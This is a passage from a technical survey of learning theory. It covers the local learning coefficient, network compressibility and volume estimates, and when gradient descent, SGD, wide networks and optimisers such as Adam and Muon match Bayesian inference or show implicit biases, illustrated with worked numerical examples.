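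In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that first learn a general method for linear regression problems and later specialise in the particular problems seen in training. They explain this as a move to a more accurate but more complex solution, and their estimates of the local learning coefficient support this explanation. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures the coefficient for individual attention heads. The coefficient's curves over training are similar across heads at first, then diverge according to what each type of head does.

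*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a related quantity, the susceptibility, to sort the patterns that the language model Pythia-14M responds to. It found 510 clusters, including one for variable names at the start of equations. In most of 30 randomly chosen clusters, a single theme described over 90% of the examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning.

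So far, the coefficient has mainly helped researchers recognise changes that had already happened. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nobody has yet used it to predict one.

### Compression

A large low-loss region should also make a network easier to compress, because its weights can be stored less precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, formalise this for codes that first describe a model and then use it to encode n examples. They prove that there is such a code whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ ln n, the same penalty as in the free energy.

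They also give an informal argument about rounding. Rounding each of d parameters to a grid with spacing h confines the setting to a cell of volume about h^d. If this cell has to fit inside a low-loss region of volume ε^λ, each parameter needs about

(λ/d) × log2(1/ε) bits

To test the connection, researchers rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. For each point, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer grids. Over large parts of training, the relationship was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fits leave out the remaining points. The coefficient and the required fineness also both tend to rise during training, so this shared trend may explain part of the match.

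The estimates of λ cannot be right in absolute terms. They were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. If λ were 500 for the largest model, the rounding formula would allow less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter.

Choosing β is a known difficulty. The theory justifies only β = 1/ln n, but this value made the sampling unstable in experiments by Urdshals and colleagues, and other values change the estimate. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that β determines how much detail of the loss the sampler can detect. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only when they come from the same model and the same sampling settings.

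### The probability of drawing a trained network at random

The learning coefficient describes how fast a volume shrinks, whereas Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself. Their region contains every weight setting that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without changing the network's behaviour by more than a small limit. They measure the change as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and altered output probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs, and usually set the limit at 0.01. The volume is the probability that the distribution of initial weights assigns to this region.

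One way to estimate the volume of the neighbourhood around a solution is to pick random directions and search along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. Before weighting by the initial distribution, the volume of a neighbourhood with d dimensions is proportional to the average of r^d. The directions with the largest r dominate this average. In 1,000 dimensions, a direction with a 1% larger r contributes about 21,000 times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the few directions with very large r, so the plain estimate can be too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

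Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. Their estimate is still best read as a lower bound on the volume. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it is too large by at least 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10^−100, but no similar bound prevents it from being far too small.

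They tested the method on image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one network by rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images while it learned to classify the training images correctly. It reached low training loss but generalised worse than a normally trained network, and its estimated volume was smaller. The volume was smaller with or without the correction for flat directions, and even when the researchers measured behaviour only on training images, where the two networks performed alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

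For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). Other parameter settings compute the same function, but counting them would hardly change this figure. For example, reordering 1,000 units in a layer gives about 10^2,568 equivalent settings, which is negligible compared with a number that has 360 million digits.

In bits, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^8 × log2(10), or about 1.2 billion. This is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 that a computer typically uses to store one. Listing every weight exactly would take fewer bits than the estimate for a whole neighbourhood of similar networks, so 39 bits cannot be the precision each weight needs.

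The excess has two likely causes. The true volume may be much larger than the lower bound, and the estimate also increases with how far training has moved the weights from the centre of the initial distribution. A weight five standard deviations from zero adds about 18 bits, regardless of how precisely it must be specified. The absolute figure is therefore a poor measure of how much information the model contains, and Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they do not know how close it is to the true value. Comparing the poisoned and normal networks is more useful, though both figures are still based on lower bounds.

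Scherlis and Belrose's results also conflict with the estimates of λ. As they lowered the permitted divergence, the volume shrank with an exponent of about d/2, as it would for a regular model. For Pythia 31M, d/2 is about 15 million, whereas Urdshals and colleagues' estimates of λ for the Pythia models are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the results differ because they used divergence instead of training loss, or because the Gaussian prior limits how far flat directions can extend.

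The sampling could produce an exponent of d/2 even if the true exponent is smaller. Along almost any random direction, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the distance r at which it reaches ε is proportional to √ε, and r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2). Only directions that stay almost entirely within the flat part of the space would reveal a smaller exponent, and a random sample is likely to miss them.

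### Finite data and gradient descent

Watanabe's formula holds in the limit of unlimited data and can be misleading at realistic sample sizes. The loss a² + 10^−8 × b² has a regular minimum with λ = 1, but b has almost no effect on the loss. On the square from −1 to 1, the area with loss below 0.0001 is about 0.04, more than 100 times as large as for a² + b². As the loss threshold ε falls, the area shrinks as if λ were 1/2 until ε approaches 10^−8, which corresponds to about 100 million examples. With less data than that, a nearly flat direction affects the volume about as much as a perfectly flat one, even though the two give different values of λ.

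The theory also assumes that learning samples the Bayesian posterior. Levine calls whether gradient descent follows the same geometry "a central open question". The ResNet-18 results show that the optimiser's settings affect the coefficient of the solution it finds, whereas the posterior does not depend on a learning rate.

Scherlis and Belrose show that gradient descent can produce a different distribution of weights from the posterior even when the loss is quadratic. Without noise, gradient descent multiplies the initial spread of the weights by e^(−ht) after time t, where h is the curvature in a given direction. In the posterior, the spread is proportional to 1/√h if the prior is broad. For curvatures of 1 and 4, the posterior is twice as wide in the flatter direction, but the distribution from gradient descent is about three million times as wide in that direction at t = 5. Adding noise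 of equal strength in all directions would correct this, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steeper directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore doubt that training samples the posterior within a region, but think the probability of ending up in a given region may still be roughly proportional to its volume.

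## When training is exactly Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule supplies a test of whether a training method conditions a fixed prior on the data. Any function f that fits the training set S has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), so P(S) cancels from the ratio between f and another such function g:

P(f|S) / P(g|S) = P(f) / P(g)

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so if training returns f ten times as often as g on one training set, it must do so on every other training set that both functions fit. Two such training sets with different ratios are enough to rule out every prior.

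Constant ratios are also sufficient if the comparison includes an empty training set, which every function fits. The prior can then only be the distribution of functions that the method returns when it has no data. Gradient descent without weight decay does not change the initial weights when there is no loss to reduce, so its prior can only be P(f), the distribution of functions that random initial weights produce. If the ratios never change and training always reaches a perfect fit, the functions it returns follow the posterior exactly.

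The test applies to parameter settings as well as functions. A method that passes for settings also passes for functions, because a function's probability is the total over its settings. But a method can pass for functions and fail for settings if it returns functions in the right proportions but favours some of each function's settings over others. With real-valued outputs, densities replace probabilities. With noisy labels, the ratio stays constant only for functions that fit equally well.

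### Weight decay finds a peak

Researchers often describe weight decay as a Gaussian prior. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, set out the correspondence. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², then minus the log of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

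loss + λ × (sum of squared weights), with λ = 1/(2τ²)

Minimising this expression finds the parameter setting where the posterior density is highest. It does not draw a sample from the posterior or average over it, and the peak can be far from a typical sample. For example, a million independent standard normal weights have their highest joint density when all of them are zero. Yet nearly every draw lies about 1,000 units from zero, and its density is lower than the density at zero by a factor of about e^500,000.

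The peak also depends on how one writes the model. In the model f(x) = abx, the slope is w = ab. Weight decay on a and b penalises a² + b², which is at least 2|ab| because (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, with equality when |a| = |b|. The smallest penalty for a slope of w is therefore 2|w|, whereas the penalty in a model with the single weight w would be w².

Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and label y, and that the label noise and the priors on the weights all have variance 1. The single-weight model then minimises (w − y)²/2 + w²/2, which gives a slope of y/2. The two-weight model in effect minimises (w − y)²/2 + |w|, which gives a slope 1 closer to zero than y, or zero if y is between −1 and 1. For a label of 3, the single-weight model has a slope of 1.5 and the two-weight model has a slope of 2. For a label of 0.5, the slopes are 0.25 and 0 respectively.

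Maximising the posterior density over the slope w itself gives yet another answer. When a and b are random, the prior density of w grows without bound near zero, so the posterior density peaks at zero whatever the label. Posterior probabilities, unlike the location of the peak, don't depend on which variables are used. For example, the probability that the slope lies between 1 and 2 is the same whether one computes it from a and b or from the distribution of w.

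### Linear models

Gradient descent can produce exact posterior samples when the model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, f(x) = θ · φ(x), and there are more parameters than examples. If the initial parameters are drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, and gradient descent on the squared error runs until the fit is perfect, the final parameters are a sample from the posterior for noiseless labels. Alexander Matthews and colleagues proved this in 2017, and *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) uses the result to estimate marginal likelihoods by training ensembles on growing portions of the data.

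The proof uses the fact that the gradient is always a linear combination of the training examples' feature vectors. Training therefore changes θ only within the span of those vectors, and the part of θ perpendicular to that span keeps its initial value. Exactly one point in the span fits all the labels, and training ends at that point plus the perpendicular part of the random initial θ.

Bayesian conditioning has the same effect. It keeps only the draws of θ that fit the labels, which fixes the part of θ within the span. Because the initial distribution is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, the part perpendicular to the span is independent of the part within it and keeps its initial distribution.

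For example, let θ1 and θ2 start as independent standard normal draws u and v, and let the data require θ1 + θ2 = 2. The gradient is the same for both parameters, so training adds the same amount, (2 − u − v)/2, to each. This gives

θ1 = 1 + (u − v)/2

which is normal with mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. For the Bayesian calculation, the covariance of θ1 with the sum is 1 and the variance of the sum is 2. Conditioning on a sum of 2 therefore gives θ1 a mean of (1/2) × 2 = 1 and a variance of 1 − 1²/2 = 1/2.

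The match disappears if the initial variances differ. If u has variance 4, gradient descent gives θ1 a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25, but conditioning gives a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.8. Making the steps for θ1 four times as large as those for θ2 restores the match. Each parameter's learning rate has to be proportional to its prior variance, and standard training does not ensure this.

When labels are noisy, the procedure needs two changes. The first adds fresh random noise to each label before training, and the second penalises distance from the random start instead of from zero. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) adopts both from earlier work by Ian Osband and colleagues. With one parameter, a standard normal prior, and a label y with noise variance 1, training minimises (θ − y − e)² + (θ − u)², where e is the added noise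 and u the start. The solution is (y + e + u)/2, which has the mean y/2 and variance 1/2 of the exact posterior, whereas ordinary weight decay on the original label would return y/2 every time.

### Early stopping

Stopping gradient descent before it fits the data resembles ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Suppose training starts from zero and takes very small steps, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, training has by then covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ht) of the distance to the best fit. Ridge regression with penalty strength λ covers a fraction h/(h + λ). The two are similar when λ = 1/t:

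| h × t | Early stopping | Ridge regression, λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Suppose a linear model is trained from zero weights by gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors. Stopping at time t gives roughly the same solution as ridge regression with penalty λ = 1/t. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s > 0, gradient flow recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the least-squares solution, and ridge regression recovers s/(s + λ). The first fraction never exceeds the second by more than 30%. If the label noise is normal with variance 1, the ridge solution is the posterior mean for a normal prior on each weight with mean zero and variance 1/λ, which equals t. Training for twice as long is therefore roughly like doubling the variance of the prior.

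The equivalence is only approximate. The prior variance in a direction with curvature h would have to be (e^(ht) − 1)/h to give exactly the early-stopping fraction. At t = 1, this is 1.7 for a curvature of 1 and 13.4 for a curvature of 4. The curvature depends on the training inputs, and it doubles if every example appears twice. The required prior therefore changes with the training set, so no fixed Gaussian prior reproduces early stopping exactly.

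### Sampling with noise

In the linear case, all the randomness comes from the initial weights. Langevin sampling, which SGLD approximates with random batches, gets its randomness from noise at every step and gradually forgets where it started. Let U(θ) be minus the log of the posterior density, which is the total loss plus the penalty that represents the prior. Each step is

θ ← θ − (ε/2) × ∇U(θ) + √ε × ξ

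where ∇U is the gradient, ε sets the step size, and ξ is fresh standard normal noise. The gradient pulls θ towards the peak and the noise spreads it out. If U is the bowl hθ²/2, the posterior has variance 1/h. Each step multiplies θ by (1 − εh/2) and adds noise of variance ε, so the variance settles at 1/(h(1 − εh/4)). For h = 1 and ε = 0.4 this is 1.11 instead of 1, and the error vanishes as the steps shrink. Weight decay in U acts as a true prior here, because the method samples the posterior instead of stopping at its peak.

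Langevin sampling works in principle for any network, but Scherlis and Belrose think it would take unrealistically long to visit all regions in the right proportions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) notes that the time needed to move from one minimum to another typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier between them.

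SGD has noise of its own, since each step uses a random batch. Mandt and colleagues asked when this noise could replace the artificial kind. They studied SGD with a constant learning rate near a minimum, where it never settles but keeps moving around. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance throughout the region, that the steps are small, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl. SGD then has a Gaussian long-run distribution. If noise and curvature have the same axes, its variance in a direction with curvature a is

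ε × c / (2 × B × a)

where ε is now the learning rate, B is the batch size, and c is the variance of a single example's gradient in that direction. With N training examples, the posterior variance is 1/(N × a). These agree if ε = 2B/(N × c), but a single learning rate can satisfy this in every direction only if the noise variance c is the same in all of them.

Suppose one direction has curvature 1 and noise variance 1, another has curvature 4 and noise variance 4, and SGD uses batches of 10 from 1,000 examples. Mandt and colleagues' criterion uses the average noise variance, 2.5, and gives a best single learning rate of 0.008. At that rate, SGD has variance 0.0004 in both directions, whereas the posterior has variance 0.001 in the flatter direction and 0.00025 in the steeper one.

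Mandt and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, SGD samples the posterior exactly if one multiplies each gradient by 2B/N times the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. This makes the steps smaller in directions with more noise. The full matrix is impractical for large models because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. Their analysis also describes only the neighbourhood of one minimum, and gives little information about which region SGD reaches.

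In deep networks, the noise is extremely uneven. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) found that in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, the noise acted in only 0.3% to 2% of the available dimensions. Mandt and colleagues' correction requires inverting the noise's covariance matrix, which is impossible when some directions have no noise. Adding a little artificial noise in every direction would make the matrix invertible.

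Chaudhari and Soatto also worked out what SGD samples when the noise is uneven. Assuming that a steady state exists and that a certain component of the motion preserves volume, they proved that SGD minimises

average of Φ − (ε/2B) × entropy

where entropy measures how spread out the distribution of weights is, and Φ is a function that depends on the architecture and data. If Φ were the loss, the result would be a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior over weights and a temperature that depends on the learning rate and batch size. They proved that Φ equals the loss only if the noise has the same strength in all directions. Otherwise, the settings that SGD visits most often need not be minima of the loss, and its path includes closed loops. In a run of 100,000 passes over shrunken MNIST images, they found slow periodic movements that purely random motion would not produce.

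*Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites evidence that the simpler Gaussian picture's assumptions about noise and a quadratic loss often fail in larger networks, in this case two deep image classifiers on CIFAR-100.

### Infinitely wide networks

Very wide networks bring back the linear case. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that their weights move so little during training that the output is almost linear in the changes:

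f(x) ≈ f0(x) + ∇f0(x) · (θ − θ0)

Here f0 is the function that the initial weights θ0 compute, and its gradients ∇f0(x) act as fixed features. The dot product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′). It measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. As width grows, Θ stops depending on the random draw of θ0 and stays constant during training.

If the network trains on one example, x′ with label y, using squared error, it ends at

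f(x) = f0(x) + [Θ(x, x′) / Θ(x′, x′)] × (y − f0(x′))

The initial function is a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel K that describes wide random networks. Replacing Θ with K in this formula gives an exact sample from that process's posterior. Training and conditioning therefore change the initial function by the same amount at x′, but training uses Θ to extend the change to other inputs, while conditioning uses K.

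The kernels differ because K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ. The earlier layers speed up learning without adding a matching amount of initial variance. The same kind of mismatch occurred with θ1 and θ2 when their step sizes did not match their variances.

We can calculate the size of the effect for the random ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose outputs for two perpendicular inputs had correlation 0.32. With the initial outputs scaled to variance 1, K(x, x′) and Θ(x, x′) are both 0.32, but K(x′, x′) is 1 and Θ(x′, x′) is 2. Conditioning therefore changes the output at x by 32% of the correction at x′, while training changes it by only 16%. If the label is 1, the average output at x is 0.32 for the posterior and 0.16 for trained networks. The variances are closer, at 0.90 for the posterior and 0.92 for trained networks.

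Lee and colleagues conclude that fully trained wide networks follow a Gaussian process that is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. Intuitively, training on no data returns draws from the Gaussian process with kernel K, so that process would have to be the prior, but conditioning it on data gives a different distribution from training the networks. The two distributions match when Θ is a multiple of K, as in linear networks without biases. Training only the last layer also gives exact posterior samples, because Θ then reduces to K, but the earlier layers stay at their random initial values.

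He and colleagues found a way to train all layers and still get posterior samples. They draw a second set of random weights, replace those in the last layer with zeros, and take the dot product of the resulting vector with ∇f0(x). Adding this fixed random function to the network's output supplies the missing initial variance. In the infinite-width limit, the trained network is then an exact posterior sample. However, the prior has kernel Θ, so it differs from the function prior of the original random network.

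### Cold posteriors

If SGD training sampled the posterior of a realistic network, careful Bayesian sampling should predict about as well as SGD. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that averaging the predictions of many posterior samples gave worse results than a single network trained with SGD. They tested a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

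"Cooling" the posterior, which means raising its density to the power 1/T for a temperature T below 1, improved predictions. At T = 0.1, each example counts ten times and the variance of a Gaussian prior shrinks to a tenth. At T = 0, only the peak remains. The image classifier did much better at temperatures below 0.1, and at 0.0001 it still beat both the true posterior and SGD. The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

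Wenzel and colleagues tested whether poor sampling caused the effect. In small networks with data drawn from the prior itself, where T = 1 must be best on average, their sampler performed best at T = 1 and agreed with a more exact method. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They also trained a network with SGD, switched to the sampler and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so the sampler had not destroyed any benefit of the initial weights.

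Their evidence suggested that the prior contributed to the effect. A typical ResNet-20 with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution put most CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. However, no choice of prior variance removed the effect.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, replied that the models assume too much label noise. People labelled CIFAR-10 carefully, so a second label for the same image would add little information, and a lower temperature can express this belief. In Gaussian-process regression, cooling to T = 0.1 is exactly equivalent to dividing both the prior variance and the noise variance by ten, but classification has no exact equivalent.

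*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) challenged the finding itself. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but more exact sampler, which took as much computation as over 60 million passes of SGD over the CIFAR-10 training images. At T = 1, the averaged predictions of 720 samples beat both a single SGD network and an ensemble of 50. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures tested.

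The 2021 study attributes most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which trains the network on flipped and shifted copies of each image. The copies carry extra information that the Bayesian formula does not count, and a lower temperature partly makes up for this. When the researchers ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmentation does not explain why the two studies disagree about film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues' text model did not use it. For that model, the two studies used different samplers and different prior variances (1 and 1/40).

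Neither result supports the idea that SGD samples the posterior exactly. If it did, a large ensemble of SGD networks should match the averaged posterior samples. The 2021 ensemble did not, although it had only 50 networks, compared with 720 posterior samples. The two also differed on heavily corrupted images, where even a single SGD network was more accurate than the averaged posterior samples.

*Priors Matter* (2025) reports the cold posterior effect in reinforcement learning, where agents playing simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures. Researchers still disagree about its cause, and *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) presents it as a sign that the Bayesian model may be wrong.

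### How extra parameters shape the posterior

It is hard to choose a better prior over weights because the posterior distribution of a single weight reveals little about what a large network has learned. Kobialka and colleagues show this with a linear network of M hidden units, f(x) = (a1b1 + … + aMbM)x, when the data fix the slope at β. If all the weights have normal priors with mean 0 and variance τ², each weight still has mean 0 in the posterior, and its variance approaches τ² as M grows. The data show up only as a covariance of β/M between the two weights of each unit. If β = 1 and M = 100, each covariance is 0.01, but the products a1b1, …, a100b100 add up to exactly 1.

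The paper calls this resemblance to the prior "prior conformity" and explains it with an argument similar to the linear proof. Larger networks have more directions that the data don't constrain, and in those directions the prior determines the posterior. A Gaussian prior favours weights that are balanced across layers, as weight decay on a and b does.

Extra parameters also seem to make the posterior easier to explore. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to ten million posterior samples for small and large networks. In small networks, samplers stayed trapped in separate regions, while in larger ones the distributions of individual weights merged into smooth shapes close to the prior. The large networks' weights were still correlated in complex ways, so the data had affected the posterior. In their tests, predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 independent sampling runs.

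## What gradient descent prefers, and whether a fixed prior can describe it

Training is exactly Bayesian only in special cases, but for some simple models researchers have proved which solution an optimiser finds. The optimiser's preference for certain solutions is called implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimiser rather than from the architecture or an explicit penalty. If one fixed prior could reproduce all such preferences, it would summarise training well even where the Bayesian formulas don't hold.

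### The widest margin

A linear classifier computes w · x, a weighted sum of its inputs, and returns the sign as the label. Training data are separable if some weight vector w gets every label right. Usually many such vectors exist, and they give different boundaries between the classes. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the direction of w with the largest margin, whatever the initial weights. Their proof covers the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), where an example's score s is w · x times the example's correct label (+1 or −1).

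Higher scores always lower this loss, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. Once the scores are large, each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to e^(−s). An example with a score of 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine the direction, and training moves the boundary away from them until moving it further would bring it too close to others.

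After t steps, the loss falls as 1/t, but the direction's distance from its limit typically falls only as 1/ln t. Halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps therefore takes a million steps in total. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero.

A fixed penalty on the weights describes this preference exactly. Gradient descent finds the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Saharon Rosset and colleagues had shown in 2004 that the weights learned with weight decay approach the same direction as the strength of the decay shrinks to zero.

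No fixed prior over classifiers reproduces this preference for the largest margin. Suppose one training set contains only the input (2, 1) and another only (1, 2), both labelled +1. In the limit, gradient descent always returns the largest-margin direction, which is (2, 1) for the first set and (1, 2) for the second. Both directions classify both inputs correctly, so under Bayes' rule the ratio of their probabilities would be the same after training on either set.

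### Adam and Muon favour other margins

Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so all weights move by similar amounts. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and developers now use it to train language models. It works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are its singular values, and Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of each update to 1.

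The margin depends on how one measures the size of the weights, so it differs between optimisers. For gradient descent, it is the smallest score divided by the Euclidean length of w. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that Adam maximises the smallest score divided by the largest absolute weight (the max-norm). *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proved the corresponding result for Muon, with the largest singular value (the spectral norm) as the measure of size.

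Adam and gradient descent can learn different linear classifiers from a single training example, (2, 1) with label +1. Starting from zero, every gradient descent step is a multiple of (2, 1), so the weight vector w points in that direction. Adam changes both weights equally, so its w points in the direction (1, 1). On the new input (1, −1.5), the gradient descent classifier gives a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the Adam classifier gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so they predict different labels.

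Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended these results beyond linear models. They studied networks with smooth activation functions, such as the square of ReLU, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. If the learning rate decays and the direction of the weights converges, the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though it may not have the largest possible margin.

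These theorems describe idealised optimisers. In practice, Adam adds a small constant ε, 10^−8 by default, to the divisor in its update. When the gradients become much smaller than ε, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out when this happens in linear models. If the step size falls as 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after on the order of (ln(1/ε))² iterations. By then the classifier nearly maximises the max-norm margin, and the weights are so large that further small steps barely change their direction. Reaching a given Euclidean margin larger than max-norm solutions achieve takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/ε. With the default ε, ln(1/ε) is about 18 and 1/ε is 100 million. The late shift towards a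 larger Euclidean margin can improve or worsen accuracy on new data.

Muon has a similar constant. Muon also only approximates the step that makes the singular values equal, usually with five rounds of a polynomial formula. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that with a fixed number of rounds and a positive constant, Muon eventually finds the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent in linear classification. Removing the constant does not restore the ideal behaviour. If the only training example is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent gives the two diagonal weights a ratio of 2, and ideal Muon gives a ratio of 1. One round of the simplest polynomial without the constant gives 1.57, which maximises neither method's margin. Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of rounds during training.

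The theorems about infinite training may therefore describe the wrong preference for a run of realistic length. This is why Gronich and Vardi leave out Adam's constant, which is typically negligible throughout training.

### Low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. In matrix completion, a learner sees some entries of a matrix and must fill in the rest, which is possible if the true matrix has low rank and enough entries are visible. Deep matrix factorisation writes the unknown matrix as a product of several matrices and trains them all by gradient descent. These matrices are full-size, so their product can have any rank. Yet Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent from small initial weights tends to return low-rank matrices, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that using more factors improves the recovery of low-rank matrices.

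The preference arises because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other factors. With two factors, a singular value of the product grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001, and the loss gradient with respect to the product is twice as large for the first as for the second. When the first has grown 1,000-fold to 1, the second has grown only √1,000-fold, to about 0.03. Without the factorisation, the second would already have reached about 0.5. Gradient descent therefore tends to learn one pattern at a time, and it can fit the data before the weaker patterns have grown.

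Muon's equal singular values remove this head start. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified Muon on linear networks and linear attention. The simplified Muon trains faster because it avoids the plateaus between learning one pattern and the next, but it no longer learns solutions in order of complexity. In the paper's experiments, Muon had difficulty finding structure that several tasks shared, and the results suggest it may be more prone to fitting spurious features.

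### A preference that no norm describes

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that factorisation minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that no norm can describe the preference in general. Their counterexample is a matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the only unobserved entry.

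Every value of x fits the data. The two singular values always multiply to 1, so one shrinks as the other grows. The matrix never has rank 1, but its effective rank can come arbitrarily close to 1. Effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. It is 2 when the singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

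| Unobserved entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where the effective rank is largest. Minimising any other norm also keeps x bounded, because every norm of this matrix grows without limit as x does.

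The direction training takes depends on the determinant of the product, which is its top-left entry x times its bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant never changes sign under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, if the factors start suitably balanced. Every exact solution has determinant x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so if the determinant starts positive, the loss can approach zero but training never reaches an exact solution. When the off-diagonal entries are close to 1 and the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, a positive determinant requires x to be above about 100. As the loss approaches zero, x and every norm go to infinity, while the effective rank falls to 1.

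With common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half the time, however small the weights are, and the theorem does not cover the other half. A Bayesian learner with normal priors on the weights of two factors would behave differently, because its distribution for x would converge as the permitted error shrank.

Although x diverges only when the observed bottom-right entry is zero, gradient descent can still conflict with norm minimisation when it isn't. If that entry were 0.01, a run with a positive determinant would push x to about 100, while the usual norms are smallest near x = 0. Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent is better described as reducing rank, and they saw a similar tendency in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a kind of nonlinear network.

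### How step size penalises steep slopes

Real gradient descent takes steps of finite length. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that this adds a preference of its own. A step of size h follows the slope at its starting point, whereas gradient flow keeps adjusting to the slope as it goes. To first order in h, the discrete steps follow the gradient flow of a modified loss

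E + (h/4) × |∇E|²

where E is the original loss and |∇E|² is the squared length of its gradient.

To derive this, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of E. Over a time h, gradient flow moves the parameters by −h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E, leaving out smaller terms. Gradient descent moves them by −h∇E. Adding a velocity of −(h/2)H∇E to the flow cancels the difference, and this velocity is minus the gradient of (h/4)|∇E|².

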